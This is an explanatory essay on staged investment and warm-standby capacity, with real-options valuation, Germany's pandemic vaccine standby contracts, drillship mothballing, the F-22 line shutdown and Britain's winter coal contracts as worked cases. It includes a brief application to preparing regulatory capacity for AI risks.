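# Staged investment and warm-standby capacity: small early commitments that allow fast expansion later

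## How a small early commitment can preserve the ability to expand

Staged investment means paying for a project in steps and deciding before each step whether to go on. Governments and companies use it, among other things, to prepare for dangers that may never come. They pay early for a small amount of capacity and keep it ready to expand quickly. A vaccine plant in Halle, Germany, is an example.

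The chemical company WACKER runs a plant where it can make mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions into the body's cells. The German government pays WACKER and its partner CordenPharma, a contract drug manufacturer, a yearly fee to keep production lines and expertise available for a pandemic, though it may never order a dose. According to the companies' *WACKER & CordenPharma Enter Pandemic Readiness on 1 June 2024* (2024), the arrangement runs for at least five years and covers 80 million doses a year.

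Economists describe such arrangements with terms from share options trading. The fee is called the *premium*, which is what a buyer pays now to obtain an option or keep it alive. Germany has three standby contracts of this kind. The draft federal budget for 2026 set aside 336.1 million euros for them, according to the federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) report *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 15 (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit)* (2025). Their combined capacity is 240 million doses a year, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *ZEPAI FAQ*, so the premium is roughly 1.40 euros per dose of yearly capacity.

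The *trigger* is the signal or rule that starts expansion. Here it is a pandemic, which sounds clearer than it is, since somebody in government has to decide that an outbreak has become one, and early enough to matter. To *exercise* the option is to use it, which here means paying for full expansion. The Bundesrechnungshof (2024) describes that moment: the government orders a vaccine of its choice, the standby fee stops, and the two sides negotiate a price for the doses. (So Germany has secured capacity without securing a price. That is a looser right than a share option, whose holder knows the exercise price from the start.)

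*Lead time* is the time from the decision to expand until the capacity works at the needed scale. Getting a plant ready from nothing took 25 months. Officials signed the contract on 3 May 2022, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts Signed for Rapid Availability of Vaccines* (2022), and confirmed that the plant was ready on 1 June 2024. WACKER's *Annual Report 2024* calls the construction a world record for a plant of its type, so another builder should probably expect to take longer. Now that the plant exists, WACKER expects to begin production "shortly after" an order. But the lead time also includes developing a vaccine and making enough doses, and a plant that makes 80 million doses a year makes fewer than seven million in a month, even at full speed.

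That leaves *readiness*, the probability that standby capacity performs as promised when the buyer calls on it. Nobody can observe this before the emergency. The office in charge of the contracts, the Center for Pandemic Vaccines and Therapeutics (ZEPAI), audited the consortium before the standby phase began and monitors it throughout the term. This is decent evidence, though weaker than a real order would provide. Circumstances can also change after an audit. BioNTech, which holds another of the three contracts, will close three German sites between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, according to APOTHEKE ADHOC's *Drei deutsche Biontech-Standorte schließen*. The closures may not affect the capacity it has promised, but they are a good reason to inspect again.

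The buyer can lose readiness too. In September 2024 the Bundesrechnungshof found ZEPAI's eight permanent posts empty and nearly all of its work in the hands of temporary staff, whose contracts would run out by the end of 2025 at the latest. (ZEPAI was still overseeing the vaccine contracts that December, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *ZEPAI Welcomes HERA Delegation for Exchange on the Future of Pandemic Preparedness* (2025).)

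### Real options and compound options

A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make or change an investment in physical or organisational capacity later. It is called "real" to distinguish it from an option on shares or other financial assets. Germany, for example, can choose whether to order vaccine from Halle, but it must pay the fee while the standby phase lasts.

A *compound option* is an option that gives its holder another option when exercised. In the primer *Real Options*, Trigeorgis gives the example of an oil company with a one-year lease on undeveloped land. The company pays for exploration, then for roads and other infrastructure, then for a processing plant, and earns nothing until it has made the last payment. Each payment buys the right to make the next one. If exploration finds little oil, or the price collapses, the company can stop and save the rest of the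 money. Exploration earns no revenue by itself, so a company that judged it on revenue alone would never explore.

The German contracts follow roughly this pattern. In a qualification phase of up to two years, companies had to prove that they had the capacity. Those that qualify then go on standby for a fee, and only after that can the government place an order. According to WACKER's *Pandemic Preparedness*, the government also has an option to raise the Halle consortium's quantity from 80 to 100 million doses a year. The oil company pays for its own first stage, but in Halle the supplier took that risk. WACKER invested more than 100 million euros in the site, and the fee began only with standby. Of the five contracts Germany signed in 2022, two ended during qualification, and the government owed nothing for them.

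### Building now, waiting, or paying for a first stage

A government facing an uncertain danger can build the whole response now, wait with nothing in place, or pay for a first stage. People often confuse the last two because both look like waiting.

A well-known argument in the economics of investment favors waiting when a project is expensive and hard to undo, and time will show whether it is worth doing. An investor who waits avoids some bad projects. Trigeorgis therefore counts the lost chance to wait as a cost of investing early, so the benefits must exceed the outlay by a good margin to justify an early start. But this argument assumes that the investor already has the right to invest later, like an oil company that holds a lease. That company can wait a year and watch the oil price because it has already paid for the right to drill. If it waits without a lease, another company will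 have the land by the time the price rises.

The warning time is the gap between a warning clear enough to act on and the moment when the response has to work. A first stage saves time that matters only when the warning time is shorter than the lead time from nothing but longer than the lead time that remains after the first stage. If the warning time is longer than the lead time from nothing, waiting is good enough. If it is shorter than the remaining lead time, only a full build in advance would have helped.

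For Halle the upper limit is about 25 months. Suppose the lower one is four months (an invented figure). The speed that Germany is paying for would then determine whether doses arrive in time in emergencies that give between four and 25 months' warning. In practice the limits aren't sharp, since a pandemic kills people month by month and late doses still save some lives. Nobody knows W beforehand, so a buyer has to guess how likely each range is.

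Waiting until an emergency begins sometimes works. Germany's health ministry bought masks in 2020, after the pandemic had begun. According to the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, the deliveries that arrived by 1 July averted a shortage in acute care. Factories were already making masks, so the lead time was only months. But the ministry bought 5.8 billion masks for 5.9 billion euros, only 1.7 billion reached users in Germany, and more than half of the total has been sent for destruction. The auditors call this massive overbuying. The ministry rejects that description, citing the state of the world market in spring 2020. Some of the waste probably came from having to work out how much to buy during the emergency.

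Building everything now is the right choice when the danger is close to certain, or when it would arrive too quickly for any first stage to be expanded in time. But the money is lost if the danger never appears or takes a form the builders did not expect. For example, a government that builds vaccine plants around a single product might find that the next virus needs a different one.

Sponsors can also misuse the idea of a first stage, because almost any weak project looks better when it is called an option on something larger. Trigeorgis is right that a small plant in a new market can be worth building at a loss, because it positions the company to expand if the market grows. But that holds only if there is a plausible next stage and the small plant makes it quicker, better informed or possible at all. A committee that meets twice a year to discuss vaccine supply is cheap and may be useful,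 but it doesn't speed up expansion if a factory would take 25 months with or without it.

### Cold, warm and hot standby

Early commitments differ in how ready for use they keep the capacity. Engineers distinguish three levels of readiness for spare machines, and the same terms apply to factories and teams.

*Cold standby* is capacity that sits idle without staff. Before using it, the operator has to restart it and requalify it, which means showing again that it meets the required standards. This resembles what Trigeorgis calls the option to shut down and restart, which is most attractive when switching between running and idle costs little. For a vaccine plant, switching probably costs a lot. WACKER took a year to recruit its more than 100 new staff in Halle, and began training them before the building was finished. If the company let those people go and shut the plant, it would still own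 the cleanrooms but might have to repeat much of that year's recruiting.

*Warm standby* is capacity that a team staffs, maintains and partly uses, so that it can expand much faster than anyone could build new capacity. WACKER's plant in Halle is a clear example. The company calls it a "warm base", with equipment and staff always on standby and raw materials in store. WACKER uses at least half of the plant's capacity for other customers, including drug companies that need active ingredients for clinical trials, and keeps the other half for vaccine production. The outside work brings in money and presumably keeps the staff in practice at switching between products, which they would have to do to fill a pandemic order. Because nobody knows which vaccine the government will want, the production rooms have no fixed pipes, and the staff can move the equipment around.

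*Hot standby* is capacity that is fully running and available immediately. Hospitals want their backup power to be as close to this as possible. Hot standby is hardly possible for a vaccine against an unknown virus, because there is nothing yet to produce. A plant could run at full capacity on another vaccine and switch over in an emergency, but it would then have to abandon its existing customers, and the switch would take time.

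### Time, information and access

Investing in a first stage can shorten the lead time for expansion, provide information, or secure access. An investor who wanted one of these may discover too late that they paid for another.

Halle mainly saves time, because WACKER has already completed the slow steps of construction, recruitment, training and qualification. The only steps left are those nobody can do in advance, such as preparing the lines for a vaccine that does not exist yet.

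A pilot is a small trial run that provides information about something its sponsors may later do at scale. In the oil example, exploration shows whether there is enough oil to justify the roads. Trigeorgis also describes a refinery that uses a new process previously tested only in a pilot plant. The refinery may look like a poor investment on its own but still be worth building as the first of a series. This kind of information does not necessarily save time. A laboratory that makes a hundred doses can show that a vaccine works, but its owner may still be two years away from having a factory. The German qualification phase also provided some information. The government learned that it would have three suppliers instead of five before it had paid a fee to the two that dropped out.

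Access means a contract or legal right to use something that somebody else controls. An oil lease provides little besides access. The company needs it to drill, but it doesn't help find oil or speed up drilling. Germany's contracts give the government a claim on the companies' production capacity in a pandemic, when other countries would presumably be bidding for the same lines. If WACKER had built the plant without such a contract, the lead time for making vaccine in Halle would be just as short, but the doses might go to someone else. A firm contract with a company that has no plant would give the buyer priority, but the buyer might have to wait two years for the factory to open.

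### Where the idea came from, and why it arises for AI

The term "real options" comes from the finance scholar Stewart Myers, who observed in 1977 that part of a company's value lies in investments it could make later, and that these opportunities behave like options on shares. Two years later Robert Geske published a formula for the value of a compound option. In the 1980s economists began to model projects that take years to finish. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman modelled research in which each round of spending reveals more about the final payoff, so the funder can stop if the prospects look poor. Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck modelled construction that has a maximum speed and that the investor can halt partway; Trigeorgis lists their work under staged investment. This research was mostly about companies and profits. A government preparing for a disaster has no market price it can use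 to value the response, which makes the calculation harder, but it faces the same sequence of decisions.

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence doubt that present evidence justifies the most expensive precautions. They propose to hold these back until there is a clear warning, such as a test in which an AI system shows a dangerous ability, or an accident that does serious harm. That can be a sensible policy, but it works only if the response can then grow fast enough. If a warning comes six months before the response has to work, and the government needs two years to hire and train inspectors, the response will be eighteen months late. A small first stage could reduce that delay, if somebody can keep the capacity on standby at a tolerable cost and those in charge order the expansion when the warning comes.

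## How to value a chain of commitments

Suppose a government can build full capacity against some danger for €100 million. If the danger is real, capacity that is ready in time prevents €300 million of harm. If it isn't, the capacity is worth nothing. Officials put the probability that the danger is real at 20%, and they will find out only when a clear warning comes or fails to come. The numbers are made up, and the example ignores discounting, which values a payment less the later it is due.

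Building now costs 100 for certain. It brings in 300 one time in five, or 60 on average, so the plan loses 40.

A government that waits with nothing in place will build late if the danger is real. Late capacity is worth only 100 and costs 100, so waiting has a net value of 0.

The government can also pay 10 now for a first stage that makes the rest quick enough to build after the warning. If the danger is real, the government pays another 100, gets the full 300 and comes out 190 ahead. If not, it loses the 10.

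| Plan | Danger real (20%) | Danger not real (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +200 | −100 | −40 |
| Wait with nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for a first stage | +190 | −10 | +30 |

The first stage is worth up to 40, because it gives a 20% chance of a gain of 200. If the premium were above 40, waiting would be better. With the premium fixed at 10, the probability can fall to 5% before the plan is no longer worthwhile, since 5% of 200 is 10. A government that puts the probability above 90% should build everything at once, because it will almost certainly need the capacity and can save the premium.

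All of the 30 depends on late capacity being much worse than timely capacity. If late capacity were worth 250 instead of 100, waiting would also yield 30, with no premium to pay. So anyone who proposes a first stage should have to say what a late response would achieve. Sometimes it achieves a lot, as Germany's late purchase of masks did. (The example also assumes that the government orders the expansion when the warning comes. If it would do so only half the time, the first stage is worth 10 instead of 30.)

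### Adding a renewal fee

Standby contracts usually charge by the year, so the buyer has more than one decision to make. Let the first payment of 10 keep the option alive for half the period, and let the government pay another 10 to keep it for the rest. Just before the renewal, news arrives. It is equally likely to raise the probability to 38% or to lower it to 2%. (The two have to average 20%. If officials expected the news to push their estimate up, they should have raised the estimate already.)

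We can value the plan by working backward from the last decision. At 38%, the right to expand is worth 76 (38% of 200), so the government pays the fee of 10 and keeps 66. At 2%, the right is worth only 4, which is less than the fee, so the government lets it lapse and gets 0. The average of 66 and 0 is 33, and subtracting the first payment of 10 gives the plan a value of 23.

If the government had to promise both payments at the start, it would pay 20 for a right worth 40 on average, and the plan would be worth 20. The right to drop out is therefore worth 3. This value comes from the half of cases in which the government saves a fee of 10 by giving up something worth 4.

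That 3 is also the most the government should pay for a break clause. Germany gave up much of its freedom to drop out when it signed a multi-year contract for Halle. That may well have been sensible, since WACKER would presumably have charged a higher fee if the government could leave after the first year.

A break clause can also be worth nothing. If the news could only move the probability to 35% or 5%, the government would never gain by dropping out, because the right to expand is worth the fee even at 5%.

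The example also shows why it can be right to continue a plan even if starting it would have been wrong. A government that must commit to both fees at the beginning needs a probability above 10% to come out ahead. Once it has paid the first fee, it needs only 5% to justify the second, because it cannot recover the first 10.

### Geske's formula

New information rarely has only two possible outcomes. Robert Geske's 1979 formula assumes that the value of the finished project moves continuously and that the holder decides on two dates whether to continue. Geske was writing about company finance. Kwok's *Compound options* explains that a share in an indebted company is already a kind of option on the company, so an option on that share is an option on an option.

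The value of the compound option today is

C = V·e^(−q·t₂)·N₂(a₁, b₁; ρ) − K·e^(−r·t₂)·N₂(a₂, b₂; ρ) − D·e^(−r·t₁)·N(a₂)

where

a₁ = [ln(V/H) + (r − q + σ²/2)·t₁] / (σ√t₁) and a₂ = a₁ − σ√t₁

b₁ = [ln(V/K) + (r − q + σ²/2)·t₂] / (σ√t₂) and b₂ = b₁ − σ√t₂

The right-hand column below gives the numbers from a worked case in the textbook chapter *Sequential Investment Options*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
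|---|---|---|
| C | value of the compound option today | 7.18 |
| V | what the finished project would be worth today | 100 |
| D | interim payment that keeps the option alive | 20 |
| K | final cost of completing the project | 80 |
| t₁, t₂ | dates of the interim and the final payment | 1 and 2 years |
| r | yearly interest rate on a safe investment | 4% |
| q | yearly earnings that the holder misses until completion, as a share of V | 4% |
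| σ | volatility: the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V | 20% |
| H | value of the project at t₁ above which the interim payment is worth making | 99.58 |
| a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | limits that the formula feeds into the normal distribution | 0.12, −0.08, 0.93, 0.65 |
| ρ | correlation between the project's movements up to t₁ and up to t₂, equal to √(t₁/t₂) | 0.71 |
| N(x) | probability that a standard normal variable is below x | N(a₂) = 0.47 |
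| N₂(x, y; ρ) | probability that two such variables with correlation ρ are below x and y | N₂(a₂, b₂; ρ) = 0.44 |
| e, ln | the constant 2.718… and the logarithm to that base | |

H has no formula of its own. A computer finds it by trying values until the remaining option, the right to pay K at t₂, is worth exactly D at t₁. With T = t₂ − t₁, the equation is

H·e^(−q·T)·N(h₁) − K·e^(−r·T)·N(h₂) = D

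where h₁ = [ln(H/K) + (r − q + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T) and h₂ = h₁ − σ√T.

The first term of the main formula is the expected value of the finished project, counting only the cases in which the holder makes both payments. The second term subtracts the expected final payment, and the third subtracts the expected interim payment. In a standby contract, D would be the renewal fee, K the cost of full expansion, and C the most that the buyer should pay as a first premium.

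In the worked case, a buyer should pay up to 7.18 today. A year later, the buyer pays the 20 if the finished project is then worth more than 99.58, and otherwise walks away. A buyer who had to promise both payments at the start would lose about 0.75, even with no premium. The right to stop is therefore worth nearly 8. Relative to the sums involved, that is far more than the 3 in the invented example, because this project is close to break-even and the holder has a good chance of wanting to walk away.

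### What volatility does to the value

If volatility were zero in this case, the option would be worthless. The project would still be worth 100 after a year, and paying 20 then and 80 a year later would be a slightly bad deal. At 20% volatility the same option is worth 7.18, although the project's average outcome is unchanged.

The extra value arises because the holder can pay to continue and collect the whole gain if the project's value rises, but can stop if it falls and lose nothing from any further fall. Larger possible moves in both directions therefore increase the value. In the renewal example, the plan is worth 20 if the news moves the probability to 35% or 5%, 23 if it moves it to 38% or 2%, and 25 if it moves it to 40% or 0%.

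It would be easy to conclude that the less anybody knows about a danger, the more an option on a response is worth. That is wrong. What matters is how far the estimate will move before the next payment falls due. Officials may be deeply unsure whether a danger is real, but if they will learn nothing before the renewal date, the right to drop out is worth nothing to them. (This is one reason to pay for a pilot, which can produce the news.)

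Volatility also tends to fall as people learn more about a project, and a formula that ignores this overvalues the project. *Compound Real Option Valuation with Phase-Specific Volatility* (Cassimon, Engelen and Yordanov, 2011) extended Geske's approach to longer chains with a separate volatility for each phase, and applied it to a European phone company's plan for mobile payments. *Sequential Investments with Stage Specific Risks and Drifts* (Adkins and Paxson, 2016) reports that the project was worth 20.14 million euros with volatility falling from 54% to 35% over four stages. Holding volatility at 54% throughout raised the value to 22.10 million. An error of 10% could change the decision in a close case, but it won't matter much for a plan that is clearly good or bad.

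### Spending step by step

Geske's investor makes two payments on fixed dates, but a company building a factory pays continuously for years and can stop at almost any point. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985; journal version 1987) models this kind of project. The builder has to spend the money in sequence, no faster than a maximum rate, and earns nothing until the project is complete. Meanwhile the value of a finished factory fluctuates, and the builder can halt work when it drops and resume if it recovers. The project is therefore a compound option with a great many stages.

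The solution is a cutoff for each point in the project, the lowest value of a finished factory at which another dollar is worth spending. In Majd and Pindyck's main example, the factory costs 6 million dollars and the builder can spend at most 1 million a year, so construction takes at least six years. Volatility is 20%, the safe interest rate is 2%, and the missed earnings are 6% of the factory's value a year. They calculated that the builder should not start until a finished factory would be worth 11.02 million, about double the discounted construction cost of 5.65 million.

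Part of that gap is unrelated to options. A builder who starts today gets the factory in six years and misses the earnings in between, so a finished factory has to be worth 8.1 million today for the project to break even. The rest is the value of waiting, which Majd and Pindyck miscalculated. *New Analysis of a Model of Time to Build* (Milne and Whalley, 1996) showed that their calculation left out a condition for stopping at the right moment. Majd and Pindyck's cutoffs therefore apply, at least approximately, to a builder who cannot stop after starting. A builder who can stop risks less by starting, so the true cutoff is lower. Milne and Whalley's formulas put it between 8.1 and 11.6 million in this example. They also found that the ordinary comparison of discounted costs and benefits is nearly right when construction is slow and delay is expensive.

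The cutoff falls as the work proceeds. In Majd and Pindyck's table, it drops from 11.02 million at the start to 1.82 million when only the last million remains to be spent. The exact figures are affected by the same mistake, but the downward trend is correct because, as with the renewal fee, money already spent should not affect the decision about the next payment.

More volatility raises both the value of the option and the cutoff. Milne and Whalley confirm this, though they find a smaller effect than Majd and Pindyck did. So when a more volatile outlook makes an option more valuable, an official has a reason to keep paying the premium, but not to expand sooner.

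The model's advice to wait until a project looks much better than break-even applies better to a full build than to a cheap first stage bought for speed. In the model, waiting only means missing some earnings, at a steady 6% a year, and the factory is just as useful whenever it opens. A government preparing for a danger has a deadline and doesn't know when it is. In the six-year example, each million spent takes a year off the remaining lead time, but the model includes no extra value for being ready sooner.

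### How well the formulas fit public safety

An oil company can use option formulas with some confidence because oil has a market price. The formulas rely on the argument that a trader could copy the option's payoff by buying and selling the underlying asset, so the option must cost as much as the copy, whatever anyone thinks about the odds. Majd and Pindyck use a version of this argument when they assume that traded assets can match changes in the factory's value.

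No traded asset matches the value of an idle vaccine line. Shares in vaccine makers may come closest, but their prices also respond to the companies' other products. Without a market price, there is no V to put into the formula and no price history from which to estimate σ. Majd and Pindyck warn that these numbers may be difficult or impossible to estimate accurately even for commercial projects.

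The choice of σ, the volatility, can determine the result. In the first example of this section, full capacity is worth 60 today (20% of 300) and costs 100 to build, and the right to build it after the warning is worth 40. The Black-Scholes formula, the standard formula for an option with a single payment, gives a very different value for that right with one year to run and no interest. At 20% volatility, which Majd and Pindyck give as the stock market's long-run average, it returns about 0.03. Getting 40 would require a volatility of more than 220%. The formula assumes that the value moves in small steps, so at 20% volatility it almost never climbs from 60 to above 100 within a year. In the example, the value jumps to 300 or drops to 0 once the truth is known, which is probably closer to how most disasters behave.

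A decision tree, like the one at the start of this section, needs a probability but no market price. For a rare danger, that probability is a judgment, and reasonable people may differ by a factor of ten. Break-even points reduce this problem. An official who cannot defend an estimate of 20% may be able to defend "more than 5% and less than 90%", which is enough to choose the first stage in the example. The benefit of 300 is also a judgment, and often a harder one. It should probably be set higher because the benefit arrives in a disaster, when people need it most. Market prices would already include that adjustment.

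Geske's fixed dates are a smaller problem. A pandemic warning can come at any time, and a buyer will want to expand then rather than wait for a renewal date. *Sequential Investment Options* lets the holder make the final payment at any time after the interim stage, which raises the value in its worked case from 7.18 to 7.86.

It matters far more that a catastrophe can end the chance to exercise the option. The holder of a share option can normally count on the market being open, but a government may get no usable warning, or find that the emergency has closed its suppliers. Some models do include a chance of losing everything. *Sequential Investment Options* describes one in which each stage carries a risk of catastrophic failure that wipes out the option. The investor in that model loses the option because the project itself has failed, whereas a government would lose it just when it needed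 the capacity.

In the two-stage example, if a real danger makes expansion impossible half the time, the first stage is worth 10 instead of 30. At three quarters of the time, it is worth nothing. Building now is still the worst choice, because it loses 40. But if timely capacity is worth 30,000 instead of 300 and everything else is unchanged, building now is worth 5,900 and the first stage 5,970. The first stage is ahead by only 70 because it can save only construction money. Building now is better if there is even a 1.2% chance that a real danger will make expansion impossible.

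Staging is harder to justify when the possible harm is enormous compared with the cost of preparing for it, because a small saving is a poor reason to accept any real chance of being too late. It is still attractive if the full response would cost too much to build on a guess, or if nobody yet knows what to build.

### What a plain decision tree keeps

A decision tree is enough to reach most of the useful conclusions without an option formula. A first stage can be worth paying for even when the full project would lose money today and the first stage earns nothing on its own. A right to stop has value only if some plausible news would make the buyer stop, and that value grows as the news becomes more decisive. Past payments are irrelevant to each renewal decision.

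Exact prices such as 7.18 do not apply to safety capacity, because V has no market price there and does not move even roughly as the formula assumes. A government also should not adopt the rule that a project must be worth double its cost before work begins. That threshold was partly a mistake even for factories, and it comes from a model in which delay does little harm.

A tree can also include costs that the formulas leave out. Majd and Pindyck assume that the builder can stop and restart for free, and they say they ignore "rusting" for simplicity. A tree can add restarting as another branch with its own cost, if someone can determine that cost.

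## When keeping capacity warm costs less than restarting it

A buyer who lets standby capacity close saves its yearly cost. If the danger then arrives, the buyer has to rebuild, and in the meantime people suffer harm that the capacity would have prevented. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how likely the danger is, how much rebuilding would cost, and how much harm the delay would cause.

### The break-even rule

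Keeping capacity warm is worthwhile if

w < λ(m·h + S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| w | yearly cost of holding the capacity | €5 million |
| λ | probability that the buyer will need it in a given year | 4% or 2% |
| m | months of delay that it saves | 6 |
| h | loss for each month of delay | €30 million |
| S | rebuilding cost that it avoids | €20 million |

The rule comes from comparing two buyers over one year. The first keeps a plant warm and pays w whatever happens. The second has closed the plant and pays nothing unless the danger arrives. If it does, the second buyer's response starts m months later than the first's, each month of delay loses h, and rebuilding costs S. The second buyer therefore loses λ(m·h + S) in an average year.

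In the worked case (the numbers are invented), an emergency costs the second buyer an extra 6 × 30 + 20 = 200 million euros. At a probability of 4% a year, that is an average of 8 million a year, so it is worth paying 5 million to keep the plant warm. At 2% the average is only 4 million, and the buyer should let the plant close. The break-even probability is 5/200, or 2.5%, which means one emergency every 40 years on average. (Forty years of holding costs also come to 200 million.)

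Delay accounts for 180 of the 200 million. A company that could wait six months without losing anything would save only the rebuilding cost, so the probability would have to exceed 25% to justify the same 5 million. A commercial owner may therefore sensibly close a plant that a government should want to keep.

If the plant works only 80% of the times the buyer calls on it, and is useless otherwise, the break-even probability rises to 3.1%.

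A buyer who applies the rule without considering cold standby can also make the wrong choice. Suppose mothballing the plant costs 1 million a year and saves two of the six months and half of the rebuilding cost. Cold standby then saves 70 million in an emergency, so it beats closing the plant if the probability of an emergency is above 1.4%. Moving from cold to warm standby costs another 4 million a year and saves a further 130 million, which is worthwhile only above 3.1%. At 2.5%, warm standby only breaks even with closing the plant, and cold standby is the best of the three. So w should be the extra cost of warm standby over the next best arrangement, and m and S should be the extra savings.

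### Mothballing, and why owners wait

Because estimates of λ change from year to year, keeping the plant can be cheaper than closing it even when the estimate falls below 2.5%. At 2%, closing the plant saves the buyer 1 million a year, but getting it back costs 20 million. Keeping it for now is therefore cheaper if there is more than a 5% chance that the buyer will want it back after next year's estimate.

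Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used oil tankers to study this problem in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Real options econometrics for aggregate tanker investment decisions* (Dikos, 2008) explains that tankers are a good example because their daily earnings are very volatile and owners cannot recover much of what they spend. An owner can build a ship, lay it up when earnings are poor, reactivate it later or sell it for scrap. Each decision has its own threshold, but the owner has to work out all four together because the value of laying up a ship depends on when it would be worth reactivating.

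Martin and Brandão, in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, applied the model to drillships, which drill for oil in deep water. They assumed a working ship costs $125,000 a day to run and a laid-up one $15,000. Laying a ship up costs $2 million, reactivating it costs $60 million, and scrapping it brings in about $31 million. A new ship costs $346.5 million. The thresholds are the daily rates oil companies would have to pay for the ship.

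| Decision | Daily rate at which to take it |
|---|---|
| Build a new ship | above $384,065 |
| Reactivate a laid-up ship | above $202,802 |
| Lay up a working ship | below $69,025 |
| Scrap a laid-up ship | below $61,233 |

Laying up a ship saves $110,000 a day. If switching were free, the owner would lay it up whenever the daily rate fell below $110,000 and reactivate it as soon as the rate recovered. But laying up and reactivating together cost $62 million, more than the owner would save in 18 months even if the rate fell to zero. So the owner keeps the ship running at a loss for a while in case rates recover. If the ship is already idle, the owner waits for a high rate before reactivating it, in case the rate falls again.

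Rates between $69,025 and $202,802 form a band of inaction, in which owners should keep working ships running and leave idle ships idle. In late 2018, the average rate, adjusted for time without work, was about $113,750. Working ships lost money every day at that rate, but their owners were still right to keep them running.

Higher switching costs widen the band between the stopping and restarting thresholds. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, gives an example based on earlier work by Dixit and by Mossin, in which production costs 20 a year. If stopping and restarting each cost 1, the owner should stop when yearly revenue falls to 18.88 and restart when it reaches 21.21. If each costs 144, the thresholds are 10.94 and 31.85. At 5%, interest on 144 is 7.2 a year, so an owner who knew that revenue would never change again would stop below 12.8 and restart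 above 27.2. The band is wider than that because there is value in waiting to see whether revenue moves back. Raising volatility from 5% to 20% widens it further, to between 7.46 and 48.82.

Mothballing can stop being worthwhile after only a moderate rise in upkeep. Martin and Brandão assumed that a laid-up drillship costs about $5.5 million a year to maintain. If that rose above roughly $7 million, the owner would do better to scrap the ship without laying it up first. The same is true if reactivation costs more than about $85 million, if scrapping brings in close to $55 million, or if volatility is below about 30%, because a recovery is unlikely in a quiet market.

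The exact thresholds are somewhat doubtful. The model values a laid-up drillship at $341 million, but buyers had recently paid only $262.5 million and $296 million for modern ones. Martin and Brandão conclude that the market was undervaluing the ships. But the model seems at least as likely to be overvaluing them, because it leaves out competitors who would enter if rates rose and so hold rates down. The model also covers only cold lay-up, although 34 of the 52 drillships laid up in December 2018 were in warm lay-up, which normally means part of the crew stays on.

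### Ending production of the F-22

The F-22A Raptor is an American stealth fighter. Before the Department of Defense decided in 2009 to end production, the Air Force asked the research organisation RAND to compare four options for the production line: close it for good, close it for two years and restart, keep it warm by building five aircraft a year for three years, or continue building 20 a year. Under each of the last three options, the Air Force would buy 75 more aircraft. The costs below are in 2008 dollars.

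| Option | Closing, storing and restarting | Average cost per aircraft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | $79 million | none built | $0.4 billion |
| Shutdown and restart | $513 million | $227 million | $17.0 billion |
| Warm line | $111 million | $213 million | $16.0 billion |
| Continued production | $79 million | $173 million | $13.0 billion |

Restarting costs $4 billion more than continuing production. Closing the line, storing the tools and starting again account for only about $430 million of that. About $3 billion comes from each aircraft costing $40 million more to build after the break, partly because workers have lost practice. A buyer who estimates S from the cost of reopening the building would leave out most of it.

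The warm line is $1 billion cheaper than a restart, but that comparison assumes the Air Force will buy all 75 aircraft. Even if the full order is uncertain, the Air Force has to buy 15 aircraft at the slow rate to keep the line open. At the option's average price, those would cost about $3.2 billion, and probably more because a slow line is inefficient. Paying that to save $1 billion on a possible later order makes sense only if the 15 aircraft are worth most of their price to the Air Force anyway.

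RAND's comparison also leaves out the value of speed. In its schedules, the restarted line and the warm line both reach 20 aircraft a year in fiscal year 2014. In the break-even rule, m is zero and all the savings come from S. A government that feared a sudden war would have to add the value of getting aircraft sooner.

The main contractors told RAND that about 20% of their subcontractors had an even chance of running into problems that might make them unavailable after a two-year gap, though few would go out of business. This evidence is second-hand because the airframe contractors did not want RAND to survey the suppliers directly.

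The F-22 line closed after 187 aircraft, but the Air Force kept most of the tools. Graser, Brancato and colleagues (2011) had calculated in *Retaining F-22A Tooling* that keeping all of the government's special tools, instead of only some, would cost an extra $17 million once and very little each year. That looks cheap compared with a $16 billion warm line.

Keeping the F-22 tooling preserved only part of the capacity to build the aircraft. In 2016 Congress told the Air Force to study restarting production, and Rogoway and Trevithick (2018) published the result in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*. Starting up would take five years and cost $9.87 billion in 2016 dollars, whereas RAND had estimated $513 million for a planned two-year gap. The whole programme would cost about $50.3 billion for 194 aircraft. About 95% of the tooling was still available and would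 cost only $228 million to refurbish. But the factories no longer existed or were busy with other aircraft, and the radar and engine were out of production. Redesigning these and two other subsystems would cost $5.77 billion, and requalifying suppliers and materials another $1.22 billion.

Rogoway and Trevithick find the start-up cost suspiciously high and think the Air Force had largely settled on its conclusion beforehand. The Air Force had a motive, because it worried that new F-22s would take money from its newer F-35 fighter. But even at half the estimate, restarting would have cost several billion dollars before the first aircraft appeared. In June 2017, Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson put the start-up cost at $7 billion to $10 billion and said there were no plans to go ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*.

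### Britain's winter coal contracts

In 2022 the British government worried that disrupted gas supplies to Europe would leave the country short of electricity. At its request, National Grid ESO, which balanced supply and demand on the grid, paid three coal power stations to stay available over the winter and said it would use them only as a last resort. The contracts covered five generating units, totalling about 2.4 gigawatts according to the figures in Current±'s *Cost of winter contingency coal units could hit £395 million*. A unit took 12 to 48 hours to warm up, so this was warm standby.

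The contracts cost £303.2 million, according to National Grid ESO's *Annual Balancing Services Spend Report 2022 / 2023* (2023), or about £125 per kilowatt for the winter. That was less than National Grid ESO's forecast of £340 million to £395 million. The money paid for coal, maintenance and keeping the units available. Starting a unit was cheap by comparison. S&P Global reported start-up costs in January 2023 of about £61,000 for Drax and £107,000 for West Burton. Almost all of the cost was therefore a premium that National Grid ESO would have owed even if the stations had never run. It recovered the money through its charges for balancing the grid.

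The operator warmed units on seven days but ran them on only one, 7 March 2023, according to National Grid ESO's *Winter Review and Consultation* (2023). No customer lost power for lack of supply that winter, and the feared shortages of gas and imported electricity did not happen.

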